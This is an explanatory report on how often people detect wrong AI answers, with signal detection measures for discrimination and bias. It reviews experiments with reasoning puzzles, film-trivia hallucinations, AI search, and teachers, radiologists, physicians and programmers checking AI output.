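# How often people catch AI mistakes, and which features of an answer help them

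## What counts as catching an AI mistake, and how is it measured?

AI assistants, AI search engines and decision aids (software that recommends a diagnosis or a verdict for a person to approve) sometimes give wrong answers. In most everyday use, nobody else reviews the answer before it reaches the person who asked, so that person is the last check on it. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how well this check works, usually under the terms automation bias, appropriate reliance or human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many now regard such oversight as perhaps the final safeguard, although researchers do not yet understand when it works.

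Published figures on how often people catch AI mistakes vary widely. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that people who consulted a chatbot on reasoning puzzles overrode about 20% of its wrong answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets and found that people resisted 80% of the wrong advice. The two teams counted different things, so both figures can be right.

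### The four steps of a catch

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked participants whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They showed some of them a chatbot's incorrect answer of yes, with supporting text that put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. To catch this mistake, a reader has to suspect that something is wrong, decide it is worth checking, find the error (213 is just under half of 430) and correct it by answering no.

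Any of these steps can fail while the others go well. A hurried reader may doubt an answer but not act on the doubt. Another may check and still reach the wrong answer. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran first, participants checked sources in 30 instances, and in 4 of those their final answer still matched ChatGPT's mistake. The steps also don't always come in order. One participant thought a wrong answer about grains of rice on a Go board was right, looked at the sources anyway, and only then noticed that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

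Gaube and colleagues divide oversight in nearly the same way, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They say it requires a visible cue, the ability to notice and interpret that cue, and the authority and means to act. However, their framework is for people whom an organisation has assigned to the job and trained. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has no such assignment, so monitoring and assessing risk depend on that person's own initiative.

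### What each kind of study can measure

The most direct method is to show people an AI answer and ask whether it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used this method with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Asking people to judge an answer alerts them that it may be wrong, so this method doesn't test whether they would become suspicious on their own. These participants could also hardly check the answers, because the study recruited high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but too little to solve the problem. The study therefore measures only part of the third step, whether a person's impression of an answer tracks its correctness. It doesn't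 measure the fourth step, because participants could mark an answer as incorrect without knowing what was wrong with it.

A stricter related method uses planted errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a commercial test of AI skill, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, in which software inserts errors into an AI-written draft and the candidate must correct the draft. Markers count the errors the candidate corrected and the true statements the candidate changed. This covers both finding and correcting errors, though exam candidates are already alert to them.

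Other experiments ask for people's final answers after they have seen the AI's answer or had the chance to request it. Kim and colleagues used two-option questions and recorded whether the participant's answer agreed with the chatbot's. This single measure combines all four steps, which is closer to real life, but when someone ends up wrong, the researcher cannot tell which step failed. Kim and colleagues also logged clicks on sources and time spent, which give some evidence of whether participants decided to check. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did not record whether participants looked anything up. They did score "I don't know" as a separate outcome, which most studies do not. A person who withholds an answer avoids the AI's mistake without correcting it, and a study without that option pushes such a person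 to repeat the mistake or guess.

Some researchers ask people for an answer before and after showing them the AI's advice, to see who changes their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves the term over-reliance for people who started with the right answer and gave it up for the AI's wrong one. When a person's first answer already matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Labels also differ between classification schemes, as a table in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows. A person who starts out wrong, sees wrong advice and still ends up right shows "appropriate reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial under-reliance" under another, while a third has no name for the case. The rest of this report uses overreliance more broadly, to mean accepting a wrong AI answer, whatever the person believed beforehand.

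Observing real use, through usage logs or surveys, is the only method in which people become suspicious and decide to check without being prompted. But usually nobody knows which answers were wrong, so researchers can't calculate what share of the mistakes people caught. People's behavior is also ambiguous, since they may ask a follow-up question out of doubt or just out of curiosity about a satisfying answer.

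### Two rates and what lies behind them

When the researcher knows which answers were wrong, two numbers describe the user's performance. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong AI answers that the user rejects or corrects. Wrong answers that the user accepts are cases of overreliance. The false rejection rate, F, is the share of correct AI answers that the user rejects. H means little without F, because a user who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. Peh and colleagues make the same point about exams, where candidates can score well by distrusting every line if markers count only the errors caught.

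Signal detection theory, a standard model in the psychology of perception, turns the two rates into two more useful quantities. It assumes that every answer leaves the user with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions form bell curves that overlap. The user rejects an answer whenever the impression passes some cut-off. With H and F in hand, one can work backwards to the distance between the curves and the position of the cut-off:

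d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1.

The first quantity, d', measures discrimination, which is how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones, whatever their general level of trust. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero, the person cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. For the confidence scores that models attach to their answers, researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under a curve. The second quantity, c, measures response bias, a person's general readiness to accept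 or reject answers whether they are right or wrong. Here c is positive when the person tends to accept answers and negative when they tend to reject them, but the sign depends on the convention. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as the "hit", which reverses the sign of c and leaves d' unchanged.

A user who detects 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a discrimination score of 0.76 and a response bias of 0.90. This means the user has a modest ability to tell wrong answers from right ones and a strong tendency to accept answers. Suppose this user reads 1,000 answers from a system that gets 50 wrong, then 1,000 from a system that gets 300 wrong.

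| | 50 wrong answers | 300 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 15 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 35 | 210 |
| Correct answers rejected | 95 | 70 |
| Share of rejections that hit a real error | 14% | 56% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 4% | 25% |
| Answers handled correctly | 870 | 720 |
| Answers handled correctly by accepting everything | 950 | 700 |

The user is the same in both columns. The arithmetic leaves out that real people look less carefully when errors are rare. With the better system, six in seven of the user's rejections are mistaken, and the user would have handled more answers correctly by accepting everything. With the worse system, the user does slightly better than by accepting everything, but a quarter of the answers they accept are false.

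Whether 30% is poor performance therefore depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the textbook rule for the best cut-off. A user should reject an answer only if the impression it leaves is more typical of wrong answers than of right ones by a certain factor. That factor is the ratio of right to wrong answers, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake on a right answer to what is at stake on a wrong one. With equal stakes, the factor is 19 in the first column and 2.3 in the second. A user whose discrimination is 0.76 will almost never meet an impression 19 times as typical of wrong answers as of right ones, so in the first column it is sensible to accept practically everything. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the factor in that column falls to 1, and accepting practically everything becomes reckless.

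The distinction between discrimination and bias matters most when researchers test an answer feature, meaning anything shown with an answer that could help a person judge it, such as a citation or a statement of confidence. For example, a warning label might make our user neutral, with a response bias of zero, but leave discrimination at 0.76. The user would then be warier of all answers but no better at telling wrong ones from right ones. The detection rate would rise from 30% to 65%, and the false rejection rate from 10% to 35%. With the better system, the user would catch about 32 errors instead of 15, but would also reject about 335 good answers instead of 95.

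In a small study, a participant who sees four wrong answers may well catch all of them or none, and the z-score of a 100% or 0% catch rate is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues use, is to add a half to the number of catches and one to the number of wrong answers, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

### Why a detection rate needs a baseline

Someone who answers a two-option question by tossing a coin rejects half of all AI answers, whether right or wrong. Their detection rate is 50%, and only their false rejection rate, also 50%, shows that they are guessing. Real data can come close to this. When Palod and colleagues showed people answers without explanations, participants accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. They therefore detected 45.8% of errors and falsely rejected 39.6% of correct answers, which gives a discrimination of 0.16.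 The user in the worked example detects a smaller share of errors but is far better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

A second baseline is what people already know. Suppose that participants ignore the AI, answer two-option questions from memory, and get 80% right. They will "detect" 80% of the AI's errors. Difficult questions have the opposite effect, so a low detection rate in a study that uses them is partly due to the questions. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions, tried them on 50 people without any help, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. They wanted participants to have a reason to engage with the chatbot's response, and they acknowledge that this selection may limit how far the results generalise. On such questions, a person who disregards the AI will reject fewer than half of its wrong answers and more than half of its right ones, which gives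 a discrimination below zero.

Giving the same questions to people without AI shows how many they would have got wrong anyway. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with a chatbot solved 31.5% of those on which it was set to give a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues built their film questions so that the AI would nearly always be wrong, and the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Both teams assigned people to conditions at random, so the drops were caused by having the AI available. Some participants gave up answers that they would otherwise have got right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues report a similar pattern on tasks like those people perform when overseeing AI systems. On items that a model had got wrong, panels of three people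 were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% when they chose from a list of candidate answers by the same model, though they caution that this comparison does not establish cause. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) includes the baseline in its definition of over-reliance, which is trusting the AI where the person would have done better alone.

The choice of cases to count matters just as much, and it accounts for much of the gap between 20% and 80%. Shaw and Nave's 20% covers only the puzzles on which people had opened the chat, and many of those people may have had no answer of their own to defend. Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which the person's own judgment already differed from the AI's, so everyone counted had a reason to doubt the advice before deciding. These people mostly kept their first judgment, rejecting 80% of the wrong advice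 but also 66% of the right advice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users overrode 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. Discrimination was roughly 0.4 in Berger's study and 0.6 in Shaw and Nave's. The group with four times the detection rate was therefore, if anything, slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

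## How often do ordinary users catch wrong answers in experiments?

Experiments with members of the public have found detection rates from about 17% to about 80%. One series of experiments did not record a detection rate, but people who could consult an AI that was nearly always wrong answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Such figures can come from very different tasks. In work from 2026, Shaw and Nave used puzzles whose answers most adults can check in a few seconds, while Marcoccia and colleagues asked about film details that few people remember.

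### Puzzles that people could have checked

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each participant solved seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems for which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

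Participants with access to a chatbot (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model) could choose to open it on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always confidently and with a short rationale. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they opened on a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. The control groups in the two later experiments adopted 74.6% and 80.0% of the wrong answers they looked at.

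Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their data support a narrower claim, because they counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender. The chatbot gave the wrong answers that people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many participants who agreed with the chatbot would have been wrong without it.

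The random assignment allows a rough estimate of how many of these errors the chatbot caused. On puzzles where the chatbot would give a wrong answer, having access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If access made no difference when they didn't open the chat, then for every 100 wrong answers they looked at, they got about 27 puzzles wrong that they would otherwise have got right. That is roughly a third of the cases that make up the 80%. In the rest, people would have been wrong anyway, although they also missed a mistake that a little arithmetic would have exposed.

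Participants who rejected a wrong answer did not always correct it. Across all three experiments, participants who looked at a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time, replaced it with the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. In the second experiment, participants given only 30 seconds per puzzle corrected 6.2% of the wrong answers. In another 13.8% of cases, they did not adopt the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Some of that 13.8% may be timeouts, which counted as wrong answers.

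In the third experiment, pay and feedback made people better at telling wrong answers from right ones. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each puzzle they got right, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they looked at, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer of the right ones (7.8% against 12.4%), so they weren't simply more suspicious of every answer. Their discrimination was about 1.2, against 0.3 in the control group, while their response bias was only slightly lower (0.8 against 1.0). Since everyone in the group got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

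Much of the gain probably came from participants working harder on the puzzles. Each participant also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and 64.2% of the group with pay and feedback got it right, against 42.4% of the control group. On puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, the two groups got 45.5% and 30.7% right. Relative to their scores without the chatbot, these are similar drops of 29% and 28%, compared with 31% in the first experiment.

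Participants had little sense of when the chatbot had misled them. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

How often participants caught wrong answers also varied a good deal from person to person. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust-in-AI questionnaire had more than four times the odds of adopting a wrong answer instead of correcting it. The odds were less than half as high for participants who scored higher by a similar margin on a two-minute intelligence test or on a questionnaire about enjoying mental effort.

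### Film details that few people remember

In the five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a total of 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They typed their answers and could always decline to give one. The AI was StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which tended to give made-up answers to such questions. For example, its replies gave Monica's car as a Fiat 500 or an Alfa Romeo, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. Participants queried the model live in the first experiment and saw pre-recorded replies from it in the other four.

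Three results from this work stand out, but they come from different experiments:

- The fall in correct answers, from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, pools the participants in the last three experiments who had no money riding on their answers.
- The fall in "don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from the second experiment, which had the highest starting point. Across the groups in the other four, with or without money at stake, 17% to 41% of answers were "don't know" without AI, and at most 8% with it.
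- The rise in confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 comes from the third experiment, the only one that asked about confidence. It too is for participants with no money at stake, whose "don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

The effect on wrong answers is larger than any of these figures suggests. In the last experiment, the AI's reply appeared automatically next to each question. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 38% of questions wrongly, 27% correctly and 35% with "don't know". Those with AI answered 92% wrongly, 7% correctly and 1% with "don't know".

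Marcoccia and colleagues do not report how often participants adopted the AI's reply, so their results don't give a detection rate. But the scores suggest that participants corrected few wrong answers. Two of the 18 recorded replies are close enough to the researchers' answer key to count as right: a green turtle, and white football shirts to which the model wrongly gave blue trim. Someone who copied every reply would therefore score 6% or 11%, depending on whether the markers accepted the shirts. Participants with AI and no money at stake averaged between 7% and 10.5% in the three experiments, about what they would have scored by copying.

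Financial incentives helped somewhat. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "don't know". With AI available, they answered 14% to 17% of the questions correctly. They also asked for the AI's reply less often in the two experiments where they had to request it. They still did badly under the payment rule. In the third experiment, where the base pay was £0.30, the average participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for the average participant without it.

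The two lines of work suggest that the effect of motivation depends on the task. Effort helps people solve puzzles, so Shaw and Nave's paid participants also did much better without the chatbot. It does little to help people remember a detail from a film, such as the colour of a turtle. In the last two film experiments, payment made no difference to accuracy without AI, but it improved accuracy with AI because participants relied less on the replies. The AI reduced the number of correct answers by two thirds among unpaid participants and by a little under half among paid participants.

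People may have been reasonable to stop saying "don't know". Nothing in the experiment showed them that this AI was bad at film trivia, and it is sensible to accept a reply from a usually reliable assistant when you don't know the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people stop saying "don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. In July 2026 they also put the questions to three stronger models, which all got Monica's car wrong but often got the other questions right. The 9% is best read as close to a worst case, in which a weak model answers obscure questions and users get no feedback.

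### Factual errors and one-sided answers in AI search

An earlier experiment used material closer to what people ask a search engine. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) paid 96 American crowd workers $3 each to rate ten answers to questions such as where to combine mountain hiking with Malbec wine. The researchers wrote four versions of each answer, two correct and two wrong, and meant the errors to be easy to spot. For the wine question, the correct versions recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the wrong ones recommended Penedès in Spain, where growers don't produce Malbec. One correct and one wrong version of each answer included a link that workers could open.

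Workers rated each answer's correctness on a four-point scale, and their ratings clustered at 3 and 4 even though half of the versions contained errors. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that users can't recognise factual errors, and report that the errors had no statistically significant effect on any rating. But their results table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect on perceived correctness, which is below their own threshold of 0.05. The effect also varied from question to question, so workers may have noticed some of the errors. The experiment can't show what share they noticed, because workers gave ratings instead of judging each answer right or wrong.

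The same team ran a second study in which 27 workers rated answers to debatable questions, such as how the Watergate scandal affected Richard Nixon's legacy. Some answers covered several viewpoints evenly, and others developed only one. The workers did notice the difference, and gave the one-sided answers lower ratings for diversity and balance. This is probably because readers can tell from the text alone that an answer presents a single viewpoint, but would need outside knowledge to tell that a fluent paragraph about Penedès names the wrong grapes.

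Other experiments on AI search record people's final decisions instead of ratings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one in which people chose between cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong product information, and the researchers measured how accurate their final purchase decisions were. Decision accuracy is closer to what matters in practice, but it isn't a detection rate either, because a buyer can overlook a wrong figure for boot space and still pick the right car.

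### The results side by side

Results vary widely across several other experiments, most of which later sections describe in full. Kim and colleagues found detection rates of 17% to 32%, depending on what accompanied the chatbot's answer. Palod and colleagues' participants detected 46% but did little better than guessing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an assistant that had always given wrong advice still persuaded people 48% of the time, or 21% if they learned the right answer after each question. The highest figure comes from *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-recording study in which 27 participants judged whether AI-generated content was hallucinated and were right 84% of the time. That figure counts both errors they caught and correct content they accepted.

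| Study | Task, participants and pay | AI answers that were wrong | Right without AI | Wrong answers rejected (right answers rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Reasoning puzzles; 359 people in a laboratory; no bonus | About half | 46% | 20% (7%) |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, control group | Reasoning puzzles; 212 people online; no bonus | About half | 42% | 20% (12%) |
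| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | Reasoning puzzles; 238 people online; 20 cents and a lottery ticket per right answer | About half | 64% | 42% (8%) |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, last three experiments, no stakes | Film details; people online; no bonus | Nearly all | 27.5% | No rate; 9% answered correctly |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, last three experiments, with stakes | Film details; people online; 10 cents gained or lost per answer | Nearly all | 27–33% | No rate; 14–17% answered correctly |
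| Łajewska and colleagues | Search answers; 96 crowd workers; $3 for ten ratings | Half | Not measured | No rate; ratings high throughout |
| Kim and colleagues | Difficult two-option factual questions | Varied by design | Under half | 17–32% |
| Palod and colleagues | Science-exam answers without explanations; 25 cents per correct verdict | Half | Low by design | 46% (40%) |
| Jones and colleagues | Science, logic and probability questions; assistant with an always-wrong record | All, before the final question | 47% | 52% not persuaded; 79% with feedback |
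| *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* | Spotting hallucinated content; 27 people, 120 judgments each | Mixed | Does not apply | No rate; 84% of all judgments correct |

### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the variation in how often people catch mistakes comes from what they already know or can work out. People who can't look anything up will rarely correct an AI's mistake unless they know the right answer, so their accuracy without AI sets a rough ceiling on corrections. That ceiling was 27.5% for the film questions and 64% for the puzzles when participants had pay and feedback. In both lines of research, people with a faulty AI ended up well below these levels. In the search experiment by Łajewska and colleagues, how familiar workers felt with a topic affected how accurate they thought an answer was, but made no measurable difference to whether they told right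 answers from wrong ones.

Having formed an opinion beforehand also matters, and goes a long way to explain the 80% in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

Most of these experiments also remove the easiest way to check a fact. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues ruled out Google and textbooks. This hardly matters for a puzzle, but a web search might well settle a question about a film. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), by contrast, describes an experiment in which some participants had the original science news article in front of them while they judged AI answers about it. Experiments without such access may understate how many wrong answers users could catch. But users who can check may not take the trouble, and the crowd workers who could click on links in 2023 still gave wrong answers high ratings.

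Whether errors are planted or natural has a less obvious effect on how often people catch them. Researchers who plant errors decide how closely the AI's mistakes match people's own. Shaw and Nave gave their chatbot the mistake that participants were already inclined to make, so the AI's answer agreed with their intuition and gave them no reason to check it. The film errors were natural ones, made by the model itself. Models tend to make natural errors on topics where reliable information is scarce, and users often know little about those topics too. The check on stronger models supports this, since the question all three got wrong, about Monica's car, was the one the researchers considered hardest. If this pattern holds generally, better models will make fewer mistakes, but users will be unable to recognise a larger share of them.

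Errors also differ in how easily a reader can detect them from the answer alone. A reader can notice that an account of Watergate is one-sided, or check a puzzle answer by adding up the prices. But one of the invented film details, a boar on the bow of a pirate ship, looks no stranger than the griffin that was actually there. Some of the recorded film replies contained other errors that could alert a fan of the film, who is least likely to need the warning. One said that Monica Bellucci plays Monica (the actress is Paola Cortellesi), and another gave a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck (it is shaped like Mexico and is on her face).

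The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than people would tolerate in an everyday product. The error rate was 30% in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, about half in the puzzle and search experiments, and close to 100% in the film experiments. Frequent errors give attentive participants more chances to become suspicious, so detection rates could be lower in ordinary use, where mistakes are rarer.

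For these reasons there is no single human detection rate, and even one set of experiments yields several. In Shaw and Nave's data, people corrected 20% of the wrong answers they looked at and rejected 27%, or 42% when they had pay and feedback. The drop in right answers relative to people working alone is easier to compare across tasks, because it accounts for how hard the questions were. People given a faulty AI gave about 30% fewer right answers than people working alone on the puzzles and 67% fewer on the film questions, although the puzzle figure includes many cases in which people never opened the chat.

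## Do professionals catch more mistakes in their own field?

Most people in the experiments so far judged answers in areas where they had no special training. A teacher checking a mark or a doctor checking a diagnosis ought to do better, because professionals often know what the right answer looks like. This knowledge should help most with finding the error, which is one of the four steps in catching a mistake. It is less clear whether expertise makes professionals more suspicious or more willing to check.

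To measure how much expertise helps, researchers have to show the same mistakes to people with more and less of it. They have done this with radiologists and programmers, but the evidence on teachers, other doctors and scientists is less direct. The evidence on lawyers comes mostly from court filings that cite invented cases, which contain only the mistakes lawyers missed.

### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

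In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 school teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI grading system. A list next to the exercise showed which of its five answers were right. In the harsh version, four were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

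In the harsh version, teachers ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought the 5 came from an AI, and 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague. In the lenient version, the averages were 1.81 points for an AI and 1.93 for a colleague, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues report that the distance in the harsh version was 22% larger for an AI, using a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' backgrounds and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.

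The label mattered less than the suggested mark. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been 3 points off. In all four groups, the average distance from the fair mark was between 46% and 64% of those 3 points, even though the teachers only had to count the right answers on a list. These averages don't give a detection rate, because about half of the teachers may have kept the 5, or most may have moved part of the way towards the fair mark. Some teachers may also have disagreed about what was fair. In comments at the end of the survey, several wrote that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's situation at home. However, the difference between the AI and the colleague in the harsh version remained when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

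This experiment is weak evidence on whether expertise helps, because it had no comparison group of non-teachers and the list removed most of the need to know the subject. It does show that professionals can leave an error partly uncorrected even when finding it takes no expertise. However, the stakes were low, since no real student's grade depended on the answer and the incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity. The effect of the AI label did not vary measurably with years of teaching. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but these subgroup comparisons are imprecise.

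Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because strictness made the AI seem competent. This explanation is doubtful because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and gave these ratings only after marking the exercise.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers had already tested experts' ability to correct algorithmic input when Goulas and colleagues called their study the first experimental evidence on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were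 wrong.

With correct suggestions, all three experience groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. From these results one can work out roughly how well each group told wrong suggestions from right ones:

| Radiologists | Right suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions corrected | Discrimination (at least) |
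|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | 25% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 18% | 46% | 0.8 |

The last column gives minimum values because it leaves out cases where a radiologist rejected a wrong suggestion but replaced it with a different wrong rating. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones without rejecting more of the right ones, so they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected.

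The benefit would also be hard to see in a hospital with an accurate AI. If the AI were wrong on 2% of mammograms and radiologists behaved as they did here, the overall accuracy of the most and least experienced groups would differ by only about three percentage points. Radiologists might catch a smaller share of the AI's errors if errors were that rare.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent trial of advice from a language model, run from June to August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% of them did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free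 advice or advice with clinically significant errors planted in it. The physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so neither their medical training nor the AI course fully protected them.

Both groups in that trial had access to the AI, so the gap between their scores combines the harm from bad advice with any help from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice made these professionals significantly less accurate than they were at baseline. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, which fits the results for radiologists.

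Doctors can also disregard good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. One possible reason is that the physicians set aside some of its correct answers.

Doctors also check AI text in routine work, when they review drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they did use. This high rate of editing isn't evidence that they caught a large share of the mistakes. The studies commonly measured message length and how much of the text clinicians changed, and a clinician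 could shorten a draft and soften its tone while leaving a wrong dose in place.

### Programmers and code that passes its checks

Programming allows a cleaner test, because researchers can plant a defect in a program and see whether it remains at the end. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who supervised a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code on its own. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much checking. Several said they looked mainly at whether the result worked. Some did not notice that they had stopped paying attention until something went visibly wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that did not exist.

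In the main study, 36 people aged 19 to 35 each supervised the agent on six short Python programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. A visible failure made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

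Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how well people think they have checked the work, which the researchers measured by asking how confident they were and how thorough they had been.
- Behavioural oversight is the checking that an observer can see, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether the person actually found and fixed the defect.

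Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results, or 39%. The rate was 17% for people who described themselves as beginners in Python, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Unlike programming experience, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced group had only seven people, and the study did not test their skill beyond a short practice task. Still, as in the study of radiologists, the most experienced group corrected roughly two to three times as many errors as the least experienced group and missed around half.

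The kind of defect mattered even more than skill. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one started at the moment the other ended. A study with different defects could easily have found a much higher or lower overall rate.

Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 attempts, including 37 of the 43 that failed. But in 29 of the failed attempts, they did nothing aimed at the particular task. They either ran only the required checks (6 attempts) or did something general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code (23 attempts). In another five, they tested for a plausible fault that wasn't the actual one. In five more, their own test exposed the defect but they misread the result. In the last four, they recognised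 the defect but failed to fix it.

Rerunning the billing example might not reveal the fault. A participant had to read the code closely or think of a case that would expose it, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. This suggests that expertise helps, because someone who knows how such programs usually go wrong is more likely to think of that case. One participant, who relied on the automatic checks, told the researchers: "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation."

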